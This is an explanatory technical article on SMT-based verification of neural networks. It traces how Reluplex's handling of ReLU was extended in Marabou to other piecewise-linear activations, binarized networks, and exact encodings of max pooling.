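# Extending SMT-based neural network verification to other activation functions, max pooling and convolutional networks

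## What does an SMT-based verifier do, and why did it begin with ReLU and fully connected layers?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input from some range, including untested ones. One family of tools translates the network and the stated behavior into equations, inequalities and either/or conditions, then passes these to a solver for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT), a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula about numbers (or other objects) true. If such values exist, the solver returns them. If it establishes that none exist, that amounts to a proof.

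SMT solvers had long been used on ordinary software before they made progress on neural networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported in *Reluplex* that earlier dedicated tools could handle at most a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Their own solver, also called Reluplex, handled networks of 300 units. It supported only one activation function, the ReLU, and they ran it only on fully connected networks.

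### Layers and activation functions

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each unit in an ordinary layer takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an *activation function* $\sigma$ to the total. In matrix form, layer $i$ computes $z_i = \sigma(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i)$, where $W_i$ holds the weights and $b_i$ the biases. Training fixes the weights and biases, so they are constants during verification.

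The *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, is a very common activation function:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

So ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. A unit is in its *active* *phase* when it passes its input on unchanged, and in its *inactive* phase when it outputs zero. ReLU is *piecewise-linear*, meaning that it is made of finitely many linear pieces. The older sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, is a smooth S-shaped curve with no straight piece.

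In a *fully connected* layer, every unit receives every output of the previous layer. If those outputs are (1, 2), a unit with weights (2, −3) and bias 1 computes 2 − 6 + 1 = −3, which the ReLU changes to 0. Another unit with weights (1, 1) and no bias computes 1 + 2 = 3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

A *convolutional* layer applies the same small set of weights, the *kernel*, at every position along the input. In one dimension, with a kernel of size two, the formula is $y_i = w_1 x_i + w_2 x_{i+1} + c$. With no bias ($c = 0$), the kernel (1, −1) turns the four inputs 3, 5, 5, 2 into the three outputs −2, 0, 3. For images, the kernel is a small grid, and each output is $y_{i,j} = \sum_{a,b} w_{a,b}\, x_{i+a,\,j+b} + c$. A 3×3 kernel moving one pixel at a time over a 5×5 image produces a 3×3 output.

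*Max pooling* shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest number in each window, $y = \max(x_1, \dots, x_k)$, and has no weights. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 2×2 windows on a 4×4 grid, where the window holding 1, 1, 5 and 6 yields 6, and the next one, holding 2, 3, 4 and 5, yields 5. A typical image classifier alternates convolution with pooling and ends with a few fully connected layers.

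### What a verifier is given and what it returns

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) writes a property as an implication: if the input $x$ lies in a set $\mathcal{X}$, then the output $f(x)$ lies in a set $\mathcal{Y}$. Solvers search for values that satisfy constraints, so a verifier searches for a violation, which is an input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output lies outside $\mathcal{Y}$. A *verification query* consists of the network, constraints on its inputs, and constraints on its outputs that describe the unwanted behaviour. SAT means that such an input exists, and the solver returns it as a counterexample. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds.

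*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) has a toy example of this reversal. The network returns its input, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the property is that the output is at least 1. The query negates this property, requiring an output below 1. The answer is SAT, with the input 0.99 as a witness.

The most studied property is *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at an input $x_0$, such as a photograph, if every $x$ with $\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \delta$ receives the same label as $x_0$. The bound means that no coordinate may change by more than $\delta$. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so a violation is an $x$ in that range for which some rival label scores at least as high as the original. With ten labels, a verifier can pose nine queries, one per rival. If all nine are UNSAT, the network is proven robust only for that photograph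 and that $\delta$.

A verifier is *sound* if it never wrongly reports a property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer and its counterexamples are real. Tools that replace a difficult function with a looser approximation are usually sound but not complete, because an input that violates the property in the approximation may not violate it in the network itself.

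### Where the either/or comes from

Most of a network translates easily into constraints. A weighted sum is a linear equation, such as $v = 2x_1 + x_2$, and a range on an input is a pair of linear inequalities. Finding values that satisfy many linear equations and inequalities at once is the feasibility part of *linear programming*. The simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in 1947, does this very well, so a network made only of weighted sums would be easy to verify.

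The ReLU spoils this. Albarghouthi encodes a unit with input $x$ and output $y$ as

$$(x > 0 \Rightarrow y = x)\ \wedge\ (x \le 0 \Rightarrow y = 0).$$

Each half of the ReLU is linear, but which half applies depends on $x$, and a linear programming solver requires all its constraints to hold at once. One approach is to fix a phase for every unit, solve the resulting linear program, and go on to the next combination of phases. $N$ ReLUs have $2^N$ combinations, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units.

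Even so, ReLU is close to the best case among useful activation functions. Once the phases are fixed, the remaining constraints are linear, so the problem stays within *linear real arithmetic*, a theory in which a solver can always reach an answer in principle. As Albarghouthi explains, allowing polynomial inequalities makes the best known algorithms take doubly exponential time in the worst case, and the general problem becomes undecidable with functions such as the exponential, which appears in the sigmoid. This is a strong reason to begin with ReLU, apart from its popularity.

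Verification began with fully connected layers for a different reason. The networks that Reluplex was developed to check, for an aircraft system described below, contained no convolutions or max pooling. Max pooling adds a new kind of constraint. A convolution does not, because it is also a weighted sum, though it may still take a solver more work once written out.

### The lazy way to handle either/or

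Reluplex is built on the *lazy* architecture, a standard method general SMT solvers use to combine logic with arithmetic. A SAT engine, which handles only true and false values, chooses among the alternatives in the formula. A *theory solver*, which handles one kind of constraint, such as linear arithmetic, then checks whether the chosen alternatives are compatible.

Albarghouthi works through the formula $x \ge 10 \wedge (x < 0 \vee y \ge 0)$. The solver first replaces the inequalities with true/false variables, giving $p \wedge (q \vee r)$. The SAT engine sets $p$ and $q$ to true. The theory solver translates this back to $x \ge 10$ and $x < 0$, finds a contradiction, and rejects the assignment. The solver then adds the clause $\neg p \vee \neg q$, and the SAT engine sets $p$ to true, $q$ to false and $r$ to true. The theory solver finds values that satisfy this assignment, $x = 10$ and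 $y = 0$, so the answer is SAT.

For a network in this form, the SAT engine chooses a phase for each ReLU. Each combination of phases produces a linear program for the theory solver, and in the worst case all $2^N$ combinations must be checked. Katz and colleagues report that this worst case also occurs in practice, which limits the approach to very small networks. They therefore extended the theory solver to handle ReLUs directly, so that the SAT engine has to choose their phases as late as possible.

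### Reluplex on a network with two ReLUs

Reluplex extends linear arithmetic with the predicate ReLU$(x, y)$, which holds exactly when $y = \max(0, x)$. A query is then what *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) calls "a conjunction of linear constraints and ReLU constraints", with no explicit disjunctions. Each unit $u$ gets two variables, $u^b$ for the weighted sum going in and $u^f$ for the value coming out. The solver may temporarily assign them values that violate ReLU$(u^b, u^f)$ and correct them later.

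Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network with one input $x$, two hidden ReLU units and one output $y$. In simplified notation, call the hidden units $u$ and $w$:

$$u^b = x, \qquad w^b = -x, \qquad y = u^f + w^f.$$

The output is the absolute value of $x$. The query restricts $x$ to $[0, 1]$ and $y$ to $[0.5, 1]$, so the right answer is SAT.

Simplex keeps its equations in a *tableau*. Each equation expresses one variable, called *basic*, in terms of others that are *non-basic*. The solver can change a non-basic variable directly, and the basic ones follow. To change a basic variable it must first *pivot*, which means rearranging an equation so that the variable swaps places with a non-basic one. For bookkeeping, each equation of the network also gets an auxiliary variable whose permitted range is exactly zero:

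$$a_1 = -x + u^b, \qquad a_2 = x + w^b, \qquad a_3 = -u^f - w^f + y.$$

Everything starts at zero, and the run goes as follows.

| Action | $x$ | $u^b$ | $u^f$ | $w^b$ | $w^f$ | $y$ | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $y$ is below 0.5 |
| Raise $y$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $a_3 = 0.5$ |
| Pivot $a_3$ with $u^f$, reset $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $u^f \ne$ ReLU$(u^b)$ |
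| Repair the ReLU by raising $u^b$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $a_1 = 0.5$ |
| Pivot $a_1$ with $x$, reset $a_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $a_2 = 0.5$ |
| Pivot $a_2$ with $w^b$, reset $a_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Reluplex differs from simplex at the third row. Every variable is within its range, so ordinary simplex would stop and report success. But $u$ outputs 0.5 on an input of 0, which violates the ReLU constraint, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5. It could also have lowered $u^f$ to 0. The change breaks a linear equation, simplex fixes it, and after two more pivots all the constraints hold, without the solver having to split into cases on whether $u$ or $w$ is active.

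However, repairs alone can continue forever. If the input range is widened to $[-1, 1]$ and the query requires $y \ge 1.5$, no input satisfies it, since $|x|$ is at most 1. But the linear constraints alone have solutions, such as $u^f = w^f = 0.75$, so simplex never finds a contradiction, and each repair of a ReLU violates another constraint. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits the query into two cases when the count reaches a threshold. Katz and colleagues found by experiment that a threshold of 5 worked well.

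Suppose the solver splits on $u$. If $u$ is active, then $u^b \ge 0$, so $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$. Then $w^b = -x$ cannot be positive, so $w$ is inactive and $y = x \le 1$, which contradicts $y \ge 1.5$. If $u$ is inactive, then $x$ lies in $[-1, 0]$, so $w$ is active and $y = -x \le 1$, which gives the same contradiction. Both cases fail, so the answer is UNSAT. Because fixing $u$ also determines whether $w$ is active, the solver checks two cases instead of the naive method's four.

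The deduction about $w$ is an instance of *bound tightening*. Whenever the tableau contains an equation $x_i = \sum_j c_j x_j$, the ranges of the variables on the right imply a range for $x_i$. Its lower limit is

$$\sum_{c_j > 0} c_j\, l(x_j) + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j\, u(x_j),$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the current lower and upper limits, and the upper limit swaps the two. If the new range of a unit's input no longer straddles zero, only one phase remains possible and the unit needs no split. Bound tightening takes time, and linear programming tools tend to use it sparingly. In Reluplex it paid for itself: Katz and colleagues often saw that, after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds fixed all the others.

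The solver can also use contradictions to undo several splits at once. If it has made eight nested splits and finds that the fifth caused the contradiction, it can abandon the sixth, seventh and eighth immediately. SAT solvers had long used this technique, called *conflict analysis*.

### The worst case stays exponential

All of this saves work on typical queries, but the worst case remains. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying a ReLU network against linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is *NP-complete*, which puts it in a class of problems for which no known algorithm avoids exponential time in general. They showed how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about true/false variables, into a network. A clause with three alternatives becomes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$, which equals 1 when at least one $q$ is 1 and 0 when all are 0.

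The claim was right, but the proof had gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs a component that forces them to be 0 or 1, or very nearly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that the original component accepts every input, including 0.5. They replaced it with $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also repaired the part of the proof that has to show a proposed solution is quick to check. The original proof used the input itself as the proposed solution, without showing that it can always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange used the list of phases instead, because once the phases are known, the remaining check is a linear program.

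Their argument also covers every other piecewise-linear activation function, so moving from ReLU to another function of that type does not put the problem in a harder class. The problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of non-linear units stays below a fixed bound, which agrees with the practical experience that each unit fixed in advance helps.

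### The aircraft experiments

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers had explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. It takes five numbers about two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

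Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing tools on eight easy queries, all satisfiable, with a limit of four hours each. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. It outperformed the SMT solvers partly because it uses floating-point arithmetic, which is faster than their exact fractions but makes the results less certain, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge. The Gurobi result is more informative because, judging by its logs, Gurobi was quick when it could avoid case splits and otherwise ran out of time.

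Then came properties that somebody might really want to know about the aircraft system. Katz and colleagues checked ten, of which these five give the range:

| Property | Networks | Answer | Total time | Split depth | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 41 | UNSAT | 110 hours | 47 | 1,522,384 |
| Intruder dead ahead and approaching: advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | UNSAT | 7.8 hours | 22 | 52,080 |
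| Intruder close, coming from the left: advice is "strong right" | 1 | UNSAT | 5.4 hours | 46 | 58,914 |
| Intruder far away: advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT | 50 hours | 50 | 548,496 |
| Large vertical gap, last advice "weak left": advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | SAT | 11 hours | 69 | 116,697 |

The split depth is the largest number of nested splits, averaged where a row covers several networks. Depths of 22 and 50 are far below the 300 that a solver would reach if it fixed every unit by splitting. Even these depths overstate the work, because a full tree of depth 22 would have about four million leaves, while the 42 networks in that row needed roughly 1,240 splits each. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a fault that simulations had already exposed.

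The same experiments show that the method was close to its limits. Verification timed out for four more networks on the first property, and for the only network tested on a further property, which covered a very large range of inputs. Running time also depended heavily on the size of the region. In a set of local robustness tests, one input took 6 seconds at $\delta = 0.01$ and about four hours at $\delta = 0.1$. Katz and colleagues could prove a stronger property, *global robustness*, only for small networks, because it compares two copies of the network over all inputs at once and so doubles the number of ReLUs. The networks in these experiments also had only five inputs, whereas a network that reads a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784.

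### Where the method stopped in 2017

Reluplex was a 2017 prototype that handled only ReLU activations in fully connected networks. Its successor, Marabou, later aimed to loosen both restrictions. Xu and colleagues still treat convolutional networks as something Reluplex cannot handle directly, and their framework runs it only on the fully connected part at the end of the network.

Katz and colleagues ended their paper by speculating that their mechanism for ReLUs would also work for other piecewise-linear layers, such as max pooling. In 2017, Lindsey Kuper, a researcher at Intel Labs, which sponsored the work and collaborated on it, also hypothesized that a similar technique should handle the max pooling layers of convolutional networks. The guess was reasonable because the maximum of several numbers is always one of those numbers, so a pooling unit, like a ReLU, becomes linear once its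 phase is known. But neither Kuper nor Katz and colleagues gave an algorithm or an experiment to support it, and the ReLU, with only two phases, is the simplest case.

For activation functions with no linear pieces, the plan was to use approximations. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, a three-page report on work in progress, said they were extending Reluplex to piecewise-linear approximations of other common activation functions. They also advised designers to consider verification when choosing a network. In their early experiments, networks with many narrow layers were generally easier for the solver than networks with a few wide ones. They listed ReLU and max pooling among the more successful cases and judged that attempts on sigmoid networks had "proved far less scalable". They gave no measurements for that comparison,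 but earlier results support it, since the sigmoid networks that SMT-based tools had managed to verify had at most 20 hidden units.

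## What must a function have for the ReLU technique to work on it?

Katz and colleagues speculated that their treatment of ReLUs would carry over to other piecewise-linear layers, but they did not say which properties of the ReLU it depends on. Later solvers make it fairly clear that the technique needs finitely many linear phases, a rule for determining the phase from known bounds, a way to handle a unit whose current values violate the function, and a linear relaxation, meaning a set of linear inequalities satisfied by every input-output pair of the function and by some other pairs. The phases alone are enough for a complete solver, but the other three determine whether it finishes in reasonable time.

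### The ingredients for ReLU

Take a unit with input $b$ and output $f$, where $l \le b \le u$. For a ReLU, the bounds settle the phase as soon as they no longer straddle zero. If the solver currently has $b = -2$ and $f = 3$, Reluplex repairs the pair by changing $f$ to 0 or $b$ to 3. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, replaced the repair with a cost, $\min(f,\ f - b)$, which measures how far the pair is from the nearer phase. The usual relaxation is a triangle around the bent line, which they took from an earlier verifier called Planet:

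$$f \ge 0, \qquad f \ge b, \qquad f \le \frac{u\,(b - l)}{u - l}.$$

The triangle can make a split unnecessary. The two-ReLU network from the earlier Reluplex example computes $|x|$ as $p + q$, with $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. With $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ and a required output of at least 1.5, Reluplex had to split because its linear constraints allowed $p = q = 0.75$. The triangles add $p \le (x+1)/2$ and $q \le (1-x)/2$. These upper bounds sum to 1 for every $x$, so a linear programming solver refutes the query without splitting.

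### The same ingredients for five other functions

A *leaky ReLU* multiplies negative inputs by a small slope $\alpha$, such as 0.01, where a ReLU would output zero. *Clip* limits a number to a range, here 0 to 1. *Sign* outputs −1 for negative inputs and 1 for all others, and *round* outputs the nearest whole number. The relaxations below apply when $l < 0 < u$, and the one for clip also requires $u > 1$.

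| Function | Phases | Cost of a violation | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $f = 0$ for $b \le 0$; $f = b$ for $b \ge 0$ | $\min(f,\ f-b)$ | $f \ge 0$, $f \ge b$, $f \le \frac{u(b-l)}{u-l}$ |
| Leaky ReLU | $f = \alpha b$ for $b \le 0$; $f = b$ for $b \ge 0$ | $\min(f-\alpha b,\ f-b)$ | $f \ge \alpha b$, $f \ge b$, $f \le \alpha l + \frac{(u-\alpha l)(b-l)}{u-l}$ |
| Absolute value | $f = -b$ for $b \le 0$; $f = b$ for $b \ge 0$ | $\min(f+b,\ f-b)$ | $f \ge -b$, $f \ge b$, $f \le -l + \frac{(u+l)(b-l)}{u-l}$ |
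| Clip | $f = 0$ for $b \le 0$; $f = b$ for $0 \le b \le 1$; $f = 1$ for $b \ge 1$ | sum of two ReLU costs | $0 \le f \le 1$, $f \ge \frac{b}{u}$, $f \le \frac{b-l}{1-l}$ |
| Sign | $f = -1$ for $b < 0$; $f = 1$ for $b \ge 0$ | $\min(1+f,\ 1-f)$ | $-1 \le f \le 1$, $f \ge \frac{2b}{u} - 1$, $f \le 1 - \frac{2b}{l}$ |
| Round | $f = k$ for $b$ within ½ of the whole number $k$ | distance from $f$ to the nearest whole number | $b - \tfrac12 \le f \le b + \tfrac12$ |

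Wu and colleagues give the cost only for ReLU and remark that it is easy to define for other piecewise-linear functions. The other entries in that column show one way to define it. In every row, the phase is known once the bounds on $b$ fall inside a single phase's range. Bounds on the output can also determine the phase, since a ReLU with $f > 0$ must be active. They are less useful for the absolute value, because an output of 3 fits an input of 3 or −3.

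Repairs also differ a little. A leaky ReLU has exactly one input for each output, so the solver can always change either the input or the output to match the other. With clip, every input of 1 or more gives an output of 1, so the solver has to choose among those inputs when it repairs the input to match that output.

The rounding function has infinitely many phases over the whole number line, so the technique works on it only once the solver has bounds on the input. An input between 0 and 255 gives 256 phases, while a ReLU has two. The technique also works on max, which has one phase for each of its inputs. It doesn't work on the sigmoid because no part of the sigmoid's curve is straight.

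### Rewriting a function as ReLUs

A solver limited to ReLUs can already handle leaky ReLU, absolute value and clip, because each has an exact rewriting:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$
$$\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$
$$\mathrm{leaky}_\alpha(x) = \alpha x + (1 - \alpha)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

For example, at $x = 3$ the formula for clip gives $3 - 2 = 1$. The absolute value can also be written with a single ReLU, as $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$.

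Rewriting clip as two ReLUs is exact but loosens the relaxation. Suppose $x$ lies between −1 and 2. At $x = 0$ the true output is 0, and the relaxation in the table allows anything from 0 to 0.5. Relaxing the two ReLUs separately allows anything from −0.33 to 0.67, because the errors of the two triangles add up. The pair of ReLUs also has four combinations of phases, one of which is impossible, since $x$ cannot be below 0 and above 1 at once. A dedicated clip constraint avoids both problems, so it can be worth adding even though the solver doesn't require it.

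Sign and round have no exact rewriting. ReLUs and weighted sums are continuous, and adding or chaining continuous functions only ever produces continuous functions. Sign jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and round jumps by 1 at every half. The nearest imitation is a steep ramp:

$$\frac{2}{\epsilon}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x + \epsilon) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)\bigr) - 1.$$

This function equals $\mathrm{sign}(x)$ except between $-\epsilon$ and 0, where it rises from −1 to 1. In that interval the approximation differs from the real network, so a solver could return a spurious counterexample or miss a real one.

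### Care at the jump

A dedicated constraint for sign removes the ramp, but the jump at zero is still a problem. Both phases of a ReLU can include zero because they agree there. For sign, zero belongs only to the positive phase, so the negative phase requires the strict inequality $b < 0$. Linear programming uses non-strict inequalities ($\le$ and $\ge$) and can't express a strict one directly.

Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, write the negative phase of the sign function as $b \le -\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that reflects the desired precision. Inputs between $-\epsilon$ and 0 then belong to neither case. They state that the procedure is sound and complete if $\epsilon$ is small enough. An UNSAT answer therefore depends on the assumption that no counterexample needs a sign input in that gap.

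The cost function for sign in the table has a related weakness. It is zero at $b = 0$ and $f = -1$, which the relaxation allows but sign does not, so a solver should check any apparent solution against sign. Round jumps at every half-integer and also needs a convention for its value there. Python, for example, rounds 0.5 down to 0 and 1.5 up to 2. If the encoding uses a different convention from the network's implementation, it describes a slightly different network.

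### One interface for all of them

The design of Marabou, the 2019 successor to Reluplex, follows this recipe closely. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes each piecewise-linear function as a separate class with the same set of methods. These methods check whether the current values satisfy the function, propose repairs, list the linear cases for a split, and derive tighter bounds. The rest of the solver calls them without depending on which function they implement, so a developer can add a function by writing one new class, without changing the search.

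The first version had only two such classes, ReLU and max. Sign was a harder test of the design than leaky ReLU or clip would have been, because sign cannot be reduced to those two.

### Binarized networks as a test

A *binarized* neural network stores each weight as a single bit, representing −1 or 1, and uses the sign function as its activation function. According to Amir and colleagues, such networks can take 32 times less memory than ordinary ones and run up to 58 times faster, which makes them attractive for small devices. Earlier verifiers translated them into pure true/false formulas for a SAT solver. This translation works only if every component is binary, but some popular designs mix binary and ordinary layers.

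Amir and colleagues added the sign function to Marabou as a new class. If a sign unit's input and output violate the function, the solver sets the output to match the input. It never adjusts the input to match the output, although it can for a ReLU. The rules for linear constraints and ReLUs did not change.

A small example in their paper shows how the relaxation tightens bounds. An input $x$ between −1 and 1 feeds two sign units, whose inputs are $3x + 1$ and $-4x + 2$, and the output $y$ is the sum of the two signs. Each unit's input can be positive or negative, so simple interval bounds give only $y \ge -2$. The relaxation gives $y \ge -\tfrac{8}{9}$. Since $y$ can only be −2, 0 or 2, this shows that the two signs are never both negative. The relaxation reaches its bound at $x = -\tfrac13$, where the first unit has an output of −1 and an input of exactly 0, the point where the sign function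 jumps.

They also changed how Marabou divides a query among parallel processors. By default it halved the range of an input, which works well only when a network has few inputs. The new strategy splits on a sign unit in an early layer, choosing one whose *polarity*, $(u + l)/(u - l)$, is close to zero, where $l$ and $u$ are the bounds on the unit's input. A unit with bounds $[-10, 10]$ has polarity 0, and splitting on it produces two subqueries of similar difficulty. A unit with bounds $[-10, 1]$ has polarity −0.82, and one subquery will probably be much easier than the other.

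The first experiment used a network for handwritten digits with six binary blocks of 10 to 50 units each, and 500 local robustness queries. With eight processor cores and 5,000 seconds per query, Marabou gave these results:

| Configuration | Queries solved, of 500 |
|---|---|
| All features on | 458 |
| Without merging consecutive weighted sums | 436 |
| Without polarity-based splitting | 218 |

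Turning off either the linear programming relaxation or a less computationally intensive form of bound propagation raised the total slightly. The relaxation sped up some UNSAT queries, but not enough to make up for its running time overall. The headline figure also needs careful interpretation, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and five of the ten perturbation sizes ranged from 1 to 15. Half of the queries therefore allowed changes at least as large as a pixel's whole range, far larger than the changes usually considered when assessing robustness.

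The second experiment is more relevant to convolutional networks. Amir and colleagues trained a small XNOR-Net, which combines sign layers with convolution and max pooling, to recognise clothing in 28×28 images. It had only five convolutional filters and an accuracy of about 71%. They posed 300 robustness queries, with perturbations from 0.05 to 0.3 and a two-hour limit for each query. Marabou solved 203. It proved 138 UNSAT, taking 9 seconds on average, and found counterexamples for 65, taking 22 minutes on average. The other 97 timed out.

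The gap between 9 seconds and 22 minutes suggests that deduction transfers to the sign function better than repair does. One likely reason is that the function is flat on both sides of its jump, so a violated unit gives the solver little indication of which way to move the inputs. Amir and colleagues say only that the search for counterexamples needs further work. They also did not compare Marabou with the SAT-based tools, so the experiments do not show which approach is better on fully binary networks.

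### From repairs to a total cost

Repairs had a weakness with ReLUs too, since they can repeat in a cycle until the solver splits. *DeepSoI*, a 2022 method by Wu and colleagues, keeps the values inside the relaxation throughout and tries to reduce to zero the total amount by which the units violate their functions. If the total reaches zero, every unit satisfies its function exactly, so the values describe a real counterexample.

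The summed cost is hard to minimise directly because each term is a minimum of two expressions. DeepSoI picks one expression per unit, which tentatively fixes the unit's phase and makes the cost linear, so a linear programming solver can minimise it quickly. If the result is above zero, DeepSoI flips the phase of a randomly chosen unit and minimises the new cost.

The network for $|x|$ shows how this goes. Let $x$ range over $[-1, 1]$ again, and ask for an output of at least 0.5. The linear programming solver might begin with $x = 0$ and $p = q = 0.25$, which lies inside both triangles but satisfies neither ReLU. Both units have an input of 0, so DeepSoI first treats both as active. The cost is

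$$(p - x) + (q + x) = p + q,$$

which is simply the output and cannot fall below 0.5. Now DeepSoI flips the second unit to inactive, and the cost becomes $(p - x) + q$. This reaches zero at $x = 0.5$, $p = 0.5$, $q = 0$, and the answer is SAT.

The search always accepts a flip that lowers the cost, and it accepts one that raises the cost by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ so that it can escape from dead ends. Wu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10, so a flip that adds 0.1 to the cost is accepted about 37% of the time. Given unlimited time, the search finds a solution if one exists, but there is no guarantee of how soon, and the search is not a practical way to prove UNSAT. The solver therefore stops searching after two rejected flips and makes a case split, preferably on the unit whose flips have changed the cost most.

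Wu and colleagues ran 990 queries on 11 networks with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs, with a one-hour limit per query. Marabou solved 463 when it solved only the relaxation at each step, 711 with DeepSoI added, and 730 with the new splitting rule as well. ERAN, a leading verifier also run on ordinary processors, solved 663. ERAN solved more than Marabou with time limits under about 30 seconds, and much of DeepSoI's advantage came from satisfiable queries. All of the networks used ReLU, so the experiments did not test how well the cost guides the search for sign or round, where it is flatter or has many more low points.

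### What Marabou supports

By 2024, DeepSoI had replaced the Reluplex procedure as Marabou's default, and the developers had implemented it for every piecewise-linear function that the tool supports. They had also changed how the solver splits a ReLU into phases. Choosing the active phase used to add the equation $f = b$, so the simplex engine had to recompute its tableau. Marabou 2.0 introduces a variable $a = f - b$ at the start, with $a \ge 0$, so that a split changes only bounds. The solver lowers the upper bound of $a$ to 0 to make the unit active, or the upper bound of $f$ to 0 to make it inactive. The variables $f - b$ and $f + b$ would work the same way for the absolute value, and the phases of the sign function are already bounds on $b$ and $f$.

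In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu and colleagues report that this change cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. They also compared the whole tool with an early version on 745 queries. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263, and median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

The supported functions fall into these groups:

| Function | Exact case analysis | Bound propagation and relaxation |
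|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value, clip, sign, round, max | yes | yes |
| Disjunctions of linear constraints | yes | yes |
| Sigmoid, tanh | no | yes, with optional refinement |
| Softmax, products of two variables | no | yes |

Users can handle a function that has no class of its own by writing out its phases as a disjunction. Round and clip are mainly for *quantized* networks, which replace floating-point numbers with small integers and so need to round values and limit them to a range. Unlike the other piecewise-linear types, round and clip still lack support for checkable proofs.

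The list seems to have changed little since. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) gives the same version of Marabou's code that its developers entered in 2023. In the July 2026 tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, Isac (2026) still teaches a separate function for each piecewise-linear constraint and the same loop of solving, checking and splitting.

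Recent work focuses on the search instead. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) connects Marabou to CaDiCaL, a modern SAT solver. CaDiCaL chooses the phases, and Marabou acts as the theory solver. When a combination of phases fails, PICID uses the linear equations that produced the contradiction to identify which phase choices contributed to it. If only 3 of 20 choices contributed, CaDiCaL avoids combining those 3 in the rest of the search.

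So far PICID handles only ReLU. Isac and colleagues call the extension to other piecewise-linear functions "straightforward" and leave it to future work. This is easy to believe for leaky ReLU, absolute value and sign, since one true/false variable per unit is enough to record the phase. Clip needs at least two variables per unit, and a round unit with 256 possible outputs needs at least eight.

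## How can max pooling be encoded exactly?

The phase of a max pooling unit $y = \max(x_1, \dots, x_k)$ depends on how its inputs compare with one another, whereas the phase of a ReLU, sign or clip unit depends on the range in which its single input lies. A solver can encode the maximum exactly in two ways. It can break the maximum into pairwise comparisons and write each one using a ReLU, or it can keep the maximum as a single constraint with one phase for each input that could be the largest. Average pooling, the other common kind, needs neither encoding because an average is a weighted sum.

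### Max written as ReLUs

The larger of two numbers is the second one plus the amount, if any, by which the first exceeds it:

$$\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b).$$

For a 2×2 window, two comparisons produce two winners and a third comparison decides between them:

$$m_1 = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad m_2 = x_4 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \qquad y = m_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(m_1 - m_2).$$

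For a window holding 1, 1, 5 and 6, this gives $m_1 = 1$, $m_2 = 6$ and $y = 6$. Each comparison eliminates one value, so a window of $k$ values needs $k - 1$ ReLUs, whatever the order of comparisons. *CAPM* (2024), a verifier for convolutional networks with max pooling, uses a chain instead of a knockout tournament, comparing the largest value so far with the next value in the window.

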